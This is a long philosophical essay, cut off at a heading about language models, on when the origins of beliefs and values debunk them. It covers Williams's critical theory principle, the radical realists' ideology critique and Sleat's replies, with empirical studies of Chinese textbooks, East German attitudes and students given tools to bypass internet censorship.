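*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* quotes a newspaper headline that dismisses a woman's apparent belief in God as "just a chemical reaction". Chemical reactions also take place in a geologist's brain when she correctly identifies a rock. If having a physical cause discredited a belief, every belief would be discredited, including the belief that the headline is true.

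The same is true of social causes. Children in the valley believe the pass is deadly in January because their parents told them so, while children who grow up far away do not. But people who misjudge the pass die in the snow, and their neighbours notice, so what parents teach about it stays close to the truth. An argument from a belief's origin discredits the belief only if the process that spreads it would have spread it even if it were false.

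G. A. Cohen gave a harder example from his own life in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He had studied philosophy at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. He noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He could hardly assume that Oxford happened to have the better arguments.

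Clever people with similar training and access to the same arguments had reached opposite conclusions, so at least one of the two universities was misleading its students, though this doesn't show which. Cohen has a reason to be less sure because able people disagree with him, and he would have that reason even if he knew nothing about how either side came to hold its view.

Some critics of ideology go further and suggest that every belief about society serves somebody's interest. The philosopher Hans-Herbert Kögler, discussing Morris's *Knowledge and Ideology*, quotes Morris's warning that once people look only for the interests behind a claim, "any appeal to truth becomes suspect". Morris expects politics to sink into cynicism and apathy as a result. But this suspicion rests on a confusion, because a belief can serve an interest and still come from a process that responds to the truth,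 as the belief about the pass does.

If the critic makes the stronger claim that interests produce *all* beliefs about society, whether or not they are correct, then her claim, like Mannheim's theory, applies to itself. It could still be true, but nobody, including her, would be justified in believing it. Rosen complains that Foucault exempted himself and described other people's "discourses of truth" as if he were watching them from outside. A critic who wants to be justified in her own views has to make the narrower claim that certain processes produce beliefs regardless of their truth, and form her own views through processes that don't.

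Kögler also argues that the critic can't avoid relying on some idea of what is true. Before she can call the quarrymen's opinion of the owner ideological, she has to understand it as an opinion about him, and to do that she must draw on beliefs that make sense to her. If she treated their remarks only as noises that the newspaper causes them to make, she couldn't tell that the remarks were about fairness. She is therefore taking part in the same discussion as the quarrymen even while she explains their opinion, though this doesn't show that her own idea of fairness is right.

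Morris himself tried to discredit a rival school by its origins. According to Kögler, he traces the purely functional criticism of ideology to frustrated bohemians of the lower middle class, in a line that includes Rousseau, Nietzsche, Hitler and Foucault. Kögler objects that the history of a way of thinking does not determine whether it is true or useful. To use the numbered argument, Morris would also have to show that bohemians would have adopted the view even if it were mistaken, and that they lack independent support for it. Foucault, for one, had studied the history of prisons at length.

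The same test applies to the critic's own side. Suppose the union in the next valley has a newspaper that calls every quarry owner unjust, however he behaves. If its readers condemn their owner with probability 0.9 whether or not he deserves it, an outsider learns nothing from their condemnation. Someone who reads both newspapers still has a 50 percent credence that the owner is unjust, and has to check the ledgers to learn more.

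### Can the critic pick out one value?

Guy Kahane examines a related argument in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). Some philosophers hold that people have certain moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and that natural selection would have favoured them whether or not they were true. Kahane calls such a process *off-track*. Proponents usually aim the argument at particular moral beliefs, such as those that favour one's own family, and keep their other moral beliefs. Kahane doubts that the argument can be limited in this way, because evolution probably influenced those other beliefs too.

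The critic in the valley faces the same difficulty. She rejects obedience because the owner's school taught it. But the school also taught that people should keep their promises and use honest weights, and she relies on these values when she calls the owner unfair. If coming from the school is enough to discredit a value, her own standards are discredited too.

She can answer by looking for a difference between the values. Suppose that schools in every valley teach honest weights, even where the union appoints the teachers, but teach obedience to the landlord only where the landlord appoints them. That would be some evidence that honesty has support apart from the landlord, although all the valleys might have taken it from an older source that was just as unreliable.

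A sceptic about all morality would therefore not be persuaded, but the critic does not have to convince him unless the quarrymen are sceptics too. They already think cheating at the scales is wrong, and she is asking only why they should trust the school about obedience more than they would trust a merchant about his own scales.

### What it means to debunk a value

The numbered argument treats beliefs and values alike. But the meaning of the claim that P promotes V "whether or not V is correct" depends on whether values can be correct.

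Suppose first that it is either true or false that quarrymen owe their landlord obedience over the rent, just as it is either true or false that the lake has a bottom. The critic claims that the school would have taught obedience even if the quarrymen didn't owe it. If she is right, and they have no other support for this belief, they should stop being confident in it. But they shouldn't conclude that it is false, for the same reason that the outsider shouldn't go below 50 percent.

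It is hard to say how a school could teach moral values more reliably. People who are wrong about a mountain pass can die in the snow, but being wrong about obedience has no such obvious consequence. If moral truths had no influence on what people believe, no way of forming moral beliefs would be sensitive to them, and the critic's argument would discredit fairness as well as obedience. Someone who believes in moral truths therefore has to hold that people can get closer to them, for instance by arguing or by listening to those who live under a rule.

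The critic can then say that the owner removed ways people might have found out they were wrong. He dismissed schoolmasters whose pupils argued and evicted families that answered back. This charge is more specific than saying that he profited from obedience.

It applies to the owner's values as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, thought that slaveholders lost the ability to reason because they never encouraged frank talk from the people around them. On a plantation, he wrote, "reason is imprisoned". A quarry owner who has heard only flattery since childhood has no better grounds for his view of what his men owe him than they have for theirs.

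If values are instead attitudes, which cannot be correct or incorrect, there is no truth about them for a process to miss. For this reason, Kahane thinks the evolutionary argument has force only against people who believe in objective moral truths. Anyone who thinks values are attitudes can agree that evolution, or a schoolbook, gave them their values without concluding that this undermines those values.

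The critic then needs a different objection, such as that the quarryman would give up the value if he knew where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *fault of reflective endorsement*. Geuss's reflective unacceptability is a stricter version because it also requires coercion. Whether there is such a fault depends on how the man responds to learning the history. If values are only attitudes and he stays grateful after reading the owner's letters, the critic can't tell him that he has overlooked something, unless he is also mistaken about a fact.

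A value may also depend on what people think they can get. In Aesop's fable, the fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his change of mind does not matter much if he would find them sweet again as soon as he could reach them. The quarryman who says he never wanted a house of his own may likewise ask for a lease on the day the owner offers one. But his case is worse than the fox's in one respect, because the fox's opinion does not affect the height of the vine, while the owner has no reason to offer a lease if none of the men asks for one.

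Srinivasan's 2019 essay suggests another use for the history of a value. This use does not depend on whether values can be correct. A genealogy can show what effects a way of thinking has, and people can then ask whether they want to keep it. The quarrymen could learn from the grandfather's letters what he expected the lesson on gratitude to achieve, and so where to look for its effects. He may have been wrong, so they would still have to check whether it had the effects he expected.

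Values also differ from beliefs in that a person who loses his reason for a value may still have to decide how to act. A quarryman who no longer has any reason to believe that the quarry can't pay more can leave the question open until somebody finds the ledgers. But he can't put off deciding whether to obey the owner, because the foreman expects him at seven. If he has lost his reason for thinking he owes the owner obedience, and has gained none for thinking he doesn't, he will have to decide on other grounds, such as the danger of the rock face, the rent, and what the other men are going to do.

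## Bernard Williams and the radical realists on power that justifies itself

The British philosopher Bernard Williams's *critical theory principle* holds that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that power itself produced their acceptance. Suppose a quarry owner argues that his rule is rightful because his workers accept it, as they show by arriving by seven every morning and cheering him on Founder's Day. If his power over them produced their acceptance, it does not support his claim.

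Geoffrey Hawthorn explains the principle in his introduction to Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), published after Williams died in 2003. A stronger group tells a story that justifies its advantage over a weaker one, and professes to believe it. If the weaker group accepts the story only because of the stronger group's power over it, its acceptance does not make the advantage legitimate. But the weaker group may also have other reasons to accept the story. A quarryman may accept the owner's story because he has worked under three worse owners, and Williams's principle gives no reason to ignore his opinion.

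Like Thomas Hobbes, Williams thought the first question in politics is how to create order out of violence. A state can do this by force, but its subjects may then ask why they should put up with it. Williams called this the *basic legitimation demand*. Rulers cannot meet it just by being strong. In a passage that appears in *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015), he wrote that if all one can say about some people is that others have power over them, there is "nothing to be said to this group to explain why they shouldn't revolt". He also thought complaints are a poor guide to whether rulers owe people a justification. Somebody always has a grievance, and the powerful may have drilled those who have none into accepting their rule.

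Without the critical theory principle, a ruler could meet the demand by indoctrinating his subjects until they agreed with him. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, sees this danger in every theory of legitimacy, since people's willingness to accept a regime may be just a product of its power. He reads Williams as relying on the question of whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Nobody in the valley has ever lived without the owner's force, so a critic there would have to guess the answer from places where people have lived without such force.

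In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams turned the principle into a test in which people ask whether they would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. This is close to Geuss's reflective unacceptability. The political theorist Matt Sleat argues in *Against Realist Ideology Critique* (2025) that Williams looked only for mistakes about how people acquire beliefs, because philosophers do not agree on what a mistake in a moral judgement would be. The critic can therefore tell the quarrymen that they are wrong about where their respect for the owner came from, and leave them to decide whether they still respect him.

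Williams also explained why disadvantaged people might care. He thought they have an interest in the most basic kind of freedom, "that of not being in the power of another", and above all in not being under a power they do not recognise. A quarryman who obeys because he fears eviction knows who has power over him. But if the owner's school formed his conscience, and he thinks he is obeying only that conscience, he can't even resent the owner's power.

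### Replacing freedom with evidence

Political realists want to begin from how politics works rather than from moral principles worked out beforehand. Critics often suspect that anyone who begins from existing society will end by approving of it. In *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*, Prinz and Rossi (2017) drew on Williams's theory of legitimacy to reply that facts about existing society can discredit it if they show that its power produced the values that justify it. They and others who take this view call themselves *radical realists*. According to Magaña (2025), a growing number of philosophers now combine realism with ideology critique.

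Radical realists accept Williams's principle but not its basis in freedom, because the value people place on freedom also has a history, which the powerful may have influenced. Their slogan comes from Geuss, who wrote in 2010 that "ethics is usually dead politics", meaning that the winners of past conflicts usually shaped what people later take for moral common sense. Williams himself had argued that autonomy could not be the foundation of the liberal state, because the same forces had produced both. Radical realists think he should have been equally wary of freedom.

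Sleat answers that he was. In a 2001 essay, Williams traced how a basic wish not to be under someone else's power became a political value, and Sleat reads this as an attempt to show that people can learn the history and still value freedom. A suspect history is a reason to examine a value before deciding whether to discard it, so critics of Williams would have to show where his examination went wrong. Rossi says he cannot take this up directly and refers to Geuss for the objection.

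Aytac (2021) raises a different problem in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. Williams wanted to derive the norms of politics from politics itself, above all from the difference between ruling people and merely dominating them. But Aytac argues that the critical theory principle is a standard for how people should acquire beliefs, and so does not come from politics. Williams could have dropped the principle or admitted that he had borrowed it from the theory of knowledge. Aytac and Rossi deliberately borrow from the theory of knowledge and drop the appeal to freedom.

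### How A's idea becomes B's

A journal editor would be reckless to rely on an author's referee report on her own paper, though she may be its best critic. People tend to judge their own affairs too kindly, so he learns very little from her praise, even if she is honest and the paper is good. Aytac and Rossi think powerful groups are in the author's position when they explain why they should have power.

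To support the comparison they cite research on *politically motivated reasoning*, which Dan Kahan summarised in 2015. When an opinion becomes a badge of membership in a group, the members tend to fit all kinds of information to it, from expert reports to what they see for themselves. Aytac and Rossi assume that a position in a hierarchy works like membership in such a group, although most of the research concerns other social identities. Their model then has these steps:

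1. Group A has power over group B.
2. A's members reason in a motivated way and arrive at an idea, L, that makes their position look legitimate.
3. Because A has more power, B comes to accept L as well, whether or not anyone in A intends this.
4. A's power also protects L from challenge, so fewer people notice what is wrong with it.
5. B's acceptance of L helps the hierarchy to last.

In the valley, A is the owner's family and L might be "his rule is fair". The owner's power does not cause the bad reasoning, since the quarrymen have self-serving opinions too. They may overrate their skill or blame the foreman for every accident, but they have no newspaper or school to spread these opinions. Aytac and Rossi claim only that people in a more equal society would have a better chance of weeding out the most biased ideas, not that they would converge on the truth.

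On their account, a critic should debunk an idea if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Spread:** hierarchical power explains why the idea is so common in the society.
- **Preservation:** the persistence of the idea helps to preserve the social order that relies on this power.

The evidence for both is a matter of probability, but the critic still has to give a yes or no verdict. If it is yes, people have a conclusive reason to stop relying on the idea and some reason to withdraw support from whatever it justified, at least until somebody offers a better justification.

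The preservation condition is puzzling in an argument about evidence. If lessons in obedience leave the men too meek to warn the owner about the rock face, the lessons may ruin him instead of keeping him in power, but the men still had no good reason to believe them. The critic relies mainly on the spread condition to show that an idea lacks support, and uses the preservation condition to identify which unsupported ideas are ideological. To meet the preservation condition, the critic must show that the idea keeps the hierarchy going, which the evidence on fear and coordination often makes doubtful.

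Aytac and Rossi avoid the genetic fallacy by criticising how an idea spread through a society rather than its content. Two people may both support absolute monarchy, one because adults drilled it into him as a child and the other because he has read Hobbes's *Leviathan* and finds it convincing. Discovering that people were drilled discredits their support for monarchy, but it doesn't weaken Hobbes's argument or show that monarchy is illegitimate. Its defenders just have to find an argument that does not depend on the monarch's power to teach it.

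They add that a belief is unjustified if a person has good reasons for it but does not hold it for those reasons. By that standard, the loyal clerk's belief is unjustified even though he has read the ledgers, because he would have believed the owner anyway.

### Neopatriarchy in the Middle East and North Africa

Aytac and Rossi apply their method to *neopatriarchy*, a term scholars use for a mixture of modern state and patriarchal family in the Middle East and North Africa. In the description they take from Valentine Moghadam, the state gives women schooling, government jobs and the vote, but keeps family laws that place them under the control of male relatives. Hisham Sharabi adds in a 1988 study that the old have authority over the young in families, tribes and religious communities. In return for complying, people get work and protection from networks of relatives and patrons, and workers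 with few or no rights may depend on these networks.

The idea that a ruler is a kind of father appears in Turkey. Meral Ugur-Cinar analysed President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's speeches in 2017 and found that he often presented himself as the father of the nation and portrayed protesters as unruly women and youngsters who did not know their place.

Aytac and Rossi identify two circular justifications of patriarchal authority, and rulers who call themselves fathers draw on both. In the first, political elites justify their rule by patriarchal values that they themselves help maintain, for instance by preserving conservative family laws against the demands of feminist movements. Aytac and Rossi argue that declining to change a law is also an exercise of power if it keeps the alternatives off the agenda. In the second, fathers and elders teach children to respect them, then cite that respect as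 the basis of their authority.

Their evidence for these steps is uneven. The speeches show what a president says, but not whether his listeners believe him or why. Aytac and Rossi concede that they do not know whether state power is the only thing that sustains patriarchal norms. For the family, they rely on Sharabi's account and on two studies of what parents pass on to their children, one on intimate partner violence in Bangladesh, which is outside the region, and the other on attitudes to gender roles.

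Parents also pass on egalitarian attitudes, so evidence that children resemble their parents does not show that hierarchy is responsible. Aytac and Rossi answer that neopatriarchal families restrict young people much more than other families that also manage to raise them. Every society needs some hierarchy to pass on its culture, but steep hierarchies probably exceed what is necessary, and the people at the top have a motive to overestimate how much is needed. The comparison is sensible, but Aytac and Rossi do not say how much hierarchy is necessary, and they give no measurements of families above and below that level.

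They describe the case as a demonstration of their approach and claim no new findings about the region. The case shows what a researcher would need to find out, including whether respect for fathers declines where family law changes.

### Teachers, doctors and men who want little

If hierarchy makes beliefs suspect, geometry may seem suspect too, since children learn it from teachers who have authority over them. Aytac and Rossi reply that a teacher's belief that she deserves her position may be self-serving even if her belief in Pythagoras's theorem is not. A good teacher also shows her pupils how to prove the theorem, so that they no longer need her authority. If a pupil believes it mainly because she said so, he has not really understood it, and Aytac and Rossi think it is fair to question the teaching.

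Patients cannot check a doctor's reasoning in this way, but they can compare results, for example those of medicine and faith healing. Most medical claims are also about something other than the standing of doctors. But in the political cases that interest Aytac and Rossi, the idea usually is the justification of the hierarchy, as in "some people are natural rulers and others natural subjects".

That reply covers geometry well, but it makes the method harder to apply to ideas that serve the powerful without mentioning them. Suppose the valley's schoolbook never praises the owner but teaches that a wise man wants little and that asking for more is a sign of a small mind. The men who believe this never ask the owner for anything, even though they do not think he deserves his position.

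The lesson meets both conditions if the owner's control of the school explains why the men want so little, and if their modest wishes help keep him in power. But the referee comparison fits it less well, since the owner is not reviewing his own conduct when he teaches others to want little. Aytac and Rossi's reply about teachers might even excuse him, because the content of his lesson does not justify the hierarchy.

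If a critic dropped the requirement about content and applied only the two conditions, she would discredit too many beliefs. The quarry owner's class teaches the men sound geology only because he pays for it, and it preserves his position by keeping the quarry profitable. The men's belief that he would evict strikers is also common because of his power, and it also keeps him secure. Both the geology and the belief about eviction meet the conditions, yet the men have excellent evidence for each.

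She does better to ask whether the owner had a stake in what the men came to believe, and whether he would have taught it regardless of its merits. He needs the geology to be right, because men who misread a rock face cost him money, but he profits from the lesson about wanting little whether or not it is right. These questions keep the point of the referee comparison, that an interested party is judging, and extend it to verdicts about other people.

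How the men came to want little also matters. If a chapel older than the quarry taught them to, and the owner has done nothing to protect the teaching, the spread condition fails. If nobody taught them to, and they stopped wanting things they could never get, the owner's power explains their contentment but his reasoning did not produce it. Aytac and Rossi's model does not describe that case. Williams's test applies more easily, since a man can ask himself whether he would still want so little if he saw that he had lowered his hopes to fit his wages.

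### Suspicion and warrant

Sleat objects that Aytac and Rossi move too quickly from suspicion to a verdict. A group's interest in a belief does not show that the interest influenced its reasoning, and even a reasonable suspicion of bias does not establish that the belief lacks support. He also thinks the charge of motivated reasoning only makes sense if the belief is wrong. If a parent refuses, despite overwhelming evidence, to believe that her child takes drugs, people who say she is deceiving herself imply that the child does take drugs.

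Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, replies with *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. He favours a version that also requires the believer to have evidence for the belief. Strong motivated reasoning makes a belief-forming process unreliable, so the resulting beliefs are unjustified even when they happen to be true. He adds that power can also corrupt beliefs through control of information and pressure to conform.

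Rossi is right that a belief can lose its support without being false. The parent may turn out to be correct if the drugs belonged to her child's friend. She would still have ignored the evidence, and people would be foolish to rely on her opinion next time.

But Sleat's other point survives. Rossi begins with processes that motivated reasoning *strongly affects*, and Sleat asked how anyone knows that it has affected a particular one. Suppose that a newspaper's reports on what a quarry can afford are right 90 percent of the time when the owner's interests have not influenced them, and 50 percent of the time when they have. A reader who sees a 50 percent chance that his interests influenced a report should expect it to be right 70 percent of the time. If she is 90 percent sure that they did, she should expect 54 percent. Suspicion gives her reason to trust the report less, but she needs strong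 evidence of bias to dismiss it almost entirely. The owner's profits alone would not be enough, but his letter to his editor would.

Sleat also objects that the method is indiscriminate. A justification of a hierarchy always suits the people at the top, so if their interest in it is enough to create suspicion, every such justification fails. Rossi admits that most radical realists would welcome this result, and thinks Sleat's real disagreement with them is political.

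This reply misses part of the objection. Even a critic who hates hierarchy needs a method that can tell a bad one from a worse one, and a method that condemns them all can't do that. Aytac and Rossi could draw a better answer from their own model, because rulers differ in how far they can protect their story from challenge. If the quarrymen elected a captain every year, and his rivals could say what they liked in the newspaper, his power would not explain why people believed in him, so his authority could pass the test even though he had an interest in it.

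Rossi also answers the philosopher Rebecca Clark, who poses a dilemma for his approach. People can usually find some other reason for a belief that supports the existing order. If any such reason is enough to justify the belief, ideology critics can debunk almost nothing, but if one suspect reason is enough to discredit it, they must reject many true beliefs that also have good support. Rossi replies that radical realists ask what actually explains why most people hold a belief. He thinks that in the cases he has in mind, good independent reasons exist but do little to explain why people hold the belief. This reply is reasonable, but it makes his position depend on evidence about why people believe things, which surveys rarely provide.

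Sleat also asks how the critic can tell which group is dominant when rival groups accuse each other of oppression. In the valley, she can check who owns the newspaper. Rossi suggests that she can also infer who has power from whose ideas have become common. If the newspaper stops printing sermons on loyalty to the owner and starts printing sermons on the duty to repay loans, the bank may now have more power than he does. This would be worth knowing even if the sermons kept no one obedient, so Rossi thinks that people who doubt that ideology stabilises societies still have a reason to study it.

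But she cannot use both methods on the same idea. If she infers the bank's power from how common its ideas are, and then dismisses those ideas because they come from the powerful, her own argument is circular. She needs other evidence of the bank's power, such as its mortgage on the quarry. An idea may also become common simply because people like it.

### Doing without morality

Radical realists avoid moral premises because they think power has distorted morality more than it has distorted standards of evidence. Aytac and Rossi reason that rulers depend more directly on ideas about duty and obedience than on ideas about what counts as proof.

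Sleat replies that the radical realists' real objection is to closeness to power, and that legal and political ideas, and even facts, can be as close to power as morality is. Some people falsely claimed that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, for example, because his right to be president depended on where he was born. Rossi accepts that critics should examine other values as well as moral ones, and claims only that evidence is *less* compromised than morality. In the valley, the ledgers support his claim, since both sides can add up the figures. But the owner and the men may disagree even about what would count as evidence that his profit is too large.

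The ban on morality has also become milder in Rossi's version. He writes that ideology critique should filter moral commitments, and that the ones that survive may guide people. Sleat had taken radical realists to reject all moral values, but Rossi says this was never their view. Filtering is close to Sleat's own recommendation to examine each value's history without deciding the result in advance.

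Sleat finally argues that avoiding morality is itself an ethical stance. This is true of some people's motives, but it does not add a moral premise to their arguments. Aytac and Rossi borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between values that decide how much evidence a researcher should demand and values that count as evidence. A critic may want stronger proof before she tells the men that the owner's story is worthless, because they may strike and lose their houses. Her concern for them affects how long she spends in the archive, but it does not change the contents of the letters.

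Sleat's objection about error is more serious. Reliability means producing mostly true beliefs, so anyone who calls the owner's school an unreliable source on obedience assumes that there are truths about obedience for it to get wrong. Sleat asked radical realists to explain what mistake rulers make when they judge protesters to be unruly. Rossi answers that his account of error concerns justification rather than truth. But he defines justification by the tendency to produce truth, so he still assumes that there are truths about obedience.

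He does not need to know which moral claims are true, because he could observe that interested parties judge badly on questions with checkable answers and infer that they also judge badly on questions without them. A critic who thinks values are only attitudes could not make this inference and would have to use Williams's test instead.

So Rossi answers Sleat on whether a belief must be false to be unjustified, but Sleat is right that interest alone does not prove bias. Radical realists can show without moral premises that the owner's story does not justify his rule. They cannot show in the same way that his rule is unjust or that the men should refuse to work under it, and they do not claim to. Rossi says his method evaluates but does not prescribe, and Aytac and Rossi leave those questions to other kinds of political theory.

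The radical realists also lose something when they give up Williams's appeal to freedom. A quarryman may agree that the schoolbook is poor evidence and be no more troubled than he would be by a misprint. Williams could tell him that another man had been deciding what the quarryman would think was right, and that this is a kind of power over him. If the quarryman does not mind that either, Williams's argument gives him no other reason to object.

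## Values instilled on purpose by states, owners and AI developers

An owner may order a lesson on gratitude in September because he expects it to bring a quiet January. The quiet January comes too late to explain the lesson, but his expectation comes before the lesson and causes it. A critic who finds this expectation in his letters has the mechanism that Rosen found missing from Marxist explanations, and she does not have to show that societies sustain themselves.

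Rosen would still not call the result ideology, because he defines ideology as coming from the structure of society rather than from anyone's plan. Ideas that someone spreads on purpose to influence others are closer to propaganda. The distinction affects what evidence a critic looks for, since planning leaves records such as letters and budgets, while an unplanned loop has to be inferred from evictions and habits. The distinction matters less to the quarryman, who would have learned the same lesson from the same book in both cases.

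Instilling a value on purpose need not be dishonest. An owner who has gratitude taught may sincerely believe it is a virtue, and parents also act on purpose when they teach their children not to steal. The critic still has to ask whether the owner would have had gratitude taught regardless of its merits.

The letters would show only what the owner wanted. The men may not have believed the lesson, and even if they did, he may not have gained from it. Kogelmann doubts that controlling schools and newspapers is enough to make people believe what they hear. States keep better records than quarry owners, and economists have used them to test whether such control works.

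### A new politics textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010 China's Communist Party gave high school students new politics textbooks that were openly meant to shape their values. In 2001 the Ministry of Education had written that schooling should give students the right outlook on life and the world and "a correct value system". The government wanted students to learn, among other things, that officials follow the law and that China has its own kind of democracy and its own path to prosperity.

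Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used the timing of the reform to find out whether the books worked. Provinces switched in different years, and within each province students who entered high school just before the switch studied entirely different books from those who entered a year later. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. They compared the last students on the old books and the first on the new ones with the same year groups in provinces that did not switch that year. A local boom or an earthquake would have affected students a year apart in much the same way, so it could hardly explain a sudden difference between them.

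Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic, and were warier of unrestrained democracy and free markets. These differences were mostly between 10 and 20 percent of a standard deviation. The books did not affect students' trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general, so they had not simply made students more trusting.

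Other lessons failed to change students as the government intended. It wanted them to care more about the environment, but their opinions moved slightly the other way, possibly by chance. Their sense of national identity and their political activity, such as voting or joining political groups, hardly changed, although they were less likely to have invested in shares or bonds.

Cantoni and colleagues measure the size of the effect with a *persuasion rate*, the share of people who adopted a view because of the new book, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8 percent, and the rate was above 20 percent on more than a quarter of the questions. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 3 to 8 percent for Fox News.

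Suppose that 50 students in 100 would have held a view anyway. A persuasion rate of 8 percent means that the new book persuades four of the other 50. If one of these 54 students wonders whether he holds the view only because of the book, he should put the chance at 4 in 54, or about 7 percent. At a rate of 20 percent, the chance is 10 in 60, or about 17 percent. The ministry can therefore know that its book persuaded some students, even though most of those who hold the view would have held it anyway.

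This should not reassure him much, because the same state wrote both books. Since the study only covers the replacement of one official textbook with another, it cannot show what he would have thought if he had read neither.

The share of students who rated their trust in local government at 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher under the new books, an increase of more than half. If the books caused the whole increase, at least a third of the students who gave that rating under the new books would not have given it otherwise. Under Williams's principle, the government could not count those students' answers in its favour, but the questionnaires don't show which ones they are.

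Students might have given the answers they thought the government wanted, out of fear or a wish to please. Cantoni and colleagues asked their questions privately and online, in a format unlike an exam, and got a wide range of answers. About 65 percent of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or below. The effect was not significantly different among risk-averse students, who had more reason to give safe answers.

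A more serious weakness is that only 18.6 percent of the students who received the survey answered it. A year later the researchers went round the dormitories and got 347 of the non-respondents to fill in a paper version. The effects were in the same direction as in the original survey on 8 of 12 topics, including trust in officials, but were quite different for political behaviour and for faith in the wisdom of ordinary people.

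Some of what changed the students' minds may have been true. The word "election" appears twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one were more likely to know that villages elect their heads. A student who learns about these elections and decides that China is more democratic than he had thought is responding to evidence, although the government chose which evidence to show him. A critic would have to find out what the book left out about the elections.

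A critic would also have to show that the students' trust helps the government. Cantoni and colleagues think the norms that schools teach may favour the people in power, though they may also help everyone to get along. They turned to the Asian Barometer, a survey of a wider public, in which about 3 percent of respondents had attended a demonstration in the past three years. Among educated people in mainland China, those with one standard deviation more trust in local officials were 2 percentage points less likely to have attended one. Cantoni and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. People whose officials have treated them well may both trust those officials and have less to demonstrate about.

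### After the regime has gone

East Germany lets us see what happens to values after the state that promoted them has disappeared. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) treat the division of Germany as a kind of experiment, since it put one people under two economic systems from 1945 to 1990. After reunification, East Germans wanted more redistribution and state intervention than West Germans did. In the published version, *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln report that the difference was especially strong among older people, and they expect it to take one or two generations to disappear.

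By 2017 the gap was closing more slowly than before. Young people born in the 1990s were also more likely to want the state to provide for families if they had a parent from East Germany. They had never attended an East German school, and the East German government could no longer benefit from their opinions. The value's usefulness to the rulers who promoted it therefore can't be what sustains it now.

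Classroom teaching may not have been the main cause even among the parents. According to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln think the effect could come from indoctrination or from people getting used to a large public sector. Older people had spent longer both hearing the doctrine and using the services, so their stronger views fit either explanation. The state planned the services, but people could have become attached to them without the state intending it.

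West Germans had also spent those 45 years getting used to a different system, so the economists' comparison does not show whose preferences were distorted, or whether anyone's were. A person who grew up with state provision may overrate it from habit, or may know its advantages better than someone who never had it. A critic who says that only the East Germans were victims of ideology needs an argument, beyond the survey, about how much a state ought to provide.

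### Beijing students and the blocked news

Chinese students in the 2010s had official textbooks and a censored internet that blocked many foreign news sites. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students in Beijing and followed them for 18 months. A lottery decided who received a free subscription to software that opens blocked sites. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, gives the number of students in the experiment as roughly 1,400.

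The software alone changed almost nothing. Nearly half the students who received only the software never used it, and according to SCCEI, fewer than 5 percent used it to read foreign news. Fear does not seem to be the main reason. Many students used the software to visit pornographic sites, although they knew it logged what they opened. When the government blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, students who noticed spent more time reading the magazine.

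Some of the students with the software also received four months of encouragement. For two months the researchers sent them newsletters about foreign news sites. For another two they sent quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find from the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. After the payments stopped, the time these students spent on foreign news sites stayed several times higher, but it was still short. SCCEI gives an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, up from almost none.

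More than a year after the encouragement ended, the students who had received it differed from the others in many of their opinions:

- Their trust in the central government was 21.3 percent lower.
- They expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.9 percent in 2017, about 0.9 points less than the other students expected.
- They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, compared with 21.1 percent of the other students.
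- They were no more likely to say that they had voted or taken part in a protest.

The typical student in this group had moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th in a ranking based on all their answers combined. The effect on knowledge was larger among students from poorer and less educated families, who had fewer other sources of information.

After reading more, the students became more pessimistic about the Chinese stock market, and their guesses about its level at the end of 2017 were slightly less accurate than the other students'. A critic can therefore say that people who escape a censor's influence have heard more than one side, but she cannot assume that their beliefs are true.

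The experiment bears on whether telling people about a suspect origin is enough to change their minds. Many of the students already knew that the government censored the news, but Chen and Yang conclude that they could not fully correct for it. A reader who knows that his newspaper leaves things out still does not know what they are. In the valley, a critic might accomplish more by printing the stories the newspaper omitted than by revealing who edits it. The students who read foreign news learned both that their own media had omitted things and what some of those things were, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

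Their initial indifference seems to support Kogelmann's doubts about what control of the press can do, as does other evidence that Chen and Yang cite. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2010 that the political slant of American newspapers largely follows what readers want. In an American experiment, researchers gave people partisan newspapers at random and found no change in their knowledge, opinions or voting. An owner who buys a newspaper in a competitive market may therefore find that its readers determine its slant.

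In Beijing, two months of newsletters and two months of paid quizzes changed what students wanted to read. The students had underestimated foreign sites because they had hardly ever seen them, and they came to trust the sites after using them. Readers' tastes may therefore come partly from censorship, even when those tastes make censorship seem unnecessary. Kogelmann can still argue that people must be inclined to like a message before a newspaper can sell it to them, but this does not show that the inclination came before the censorship.

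The change did not spread far. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang (2019) calculate that this effect is too small to inform most students, and that censorship could therefore survive even if many more people got the software.

Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want freer information "need to tell people where to look". The researchers had done this by choosing a newspaper for the students and paying them to read it, so Geuss's question about the critic's class also applies to the researchers. In their favour, the students could still read everything they had read before, and no one paid them to continue after March 2016. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students bought a subscription when the free one ended.

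### What language models write about politicians

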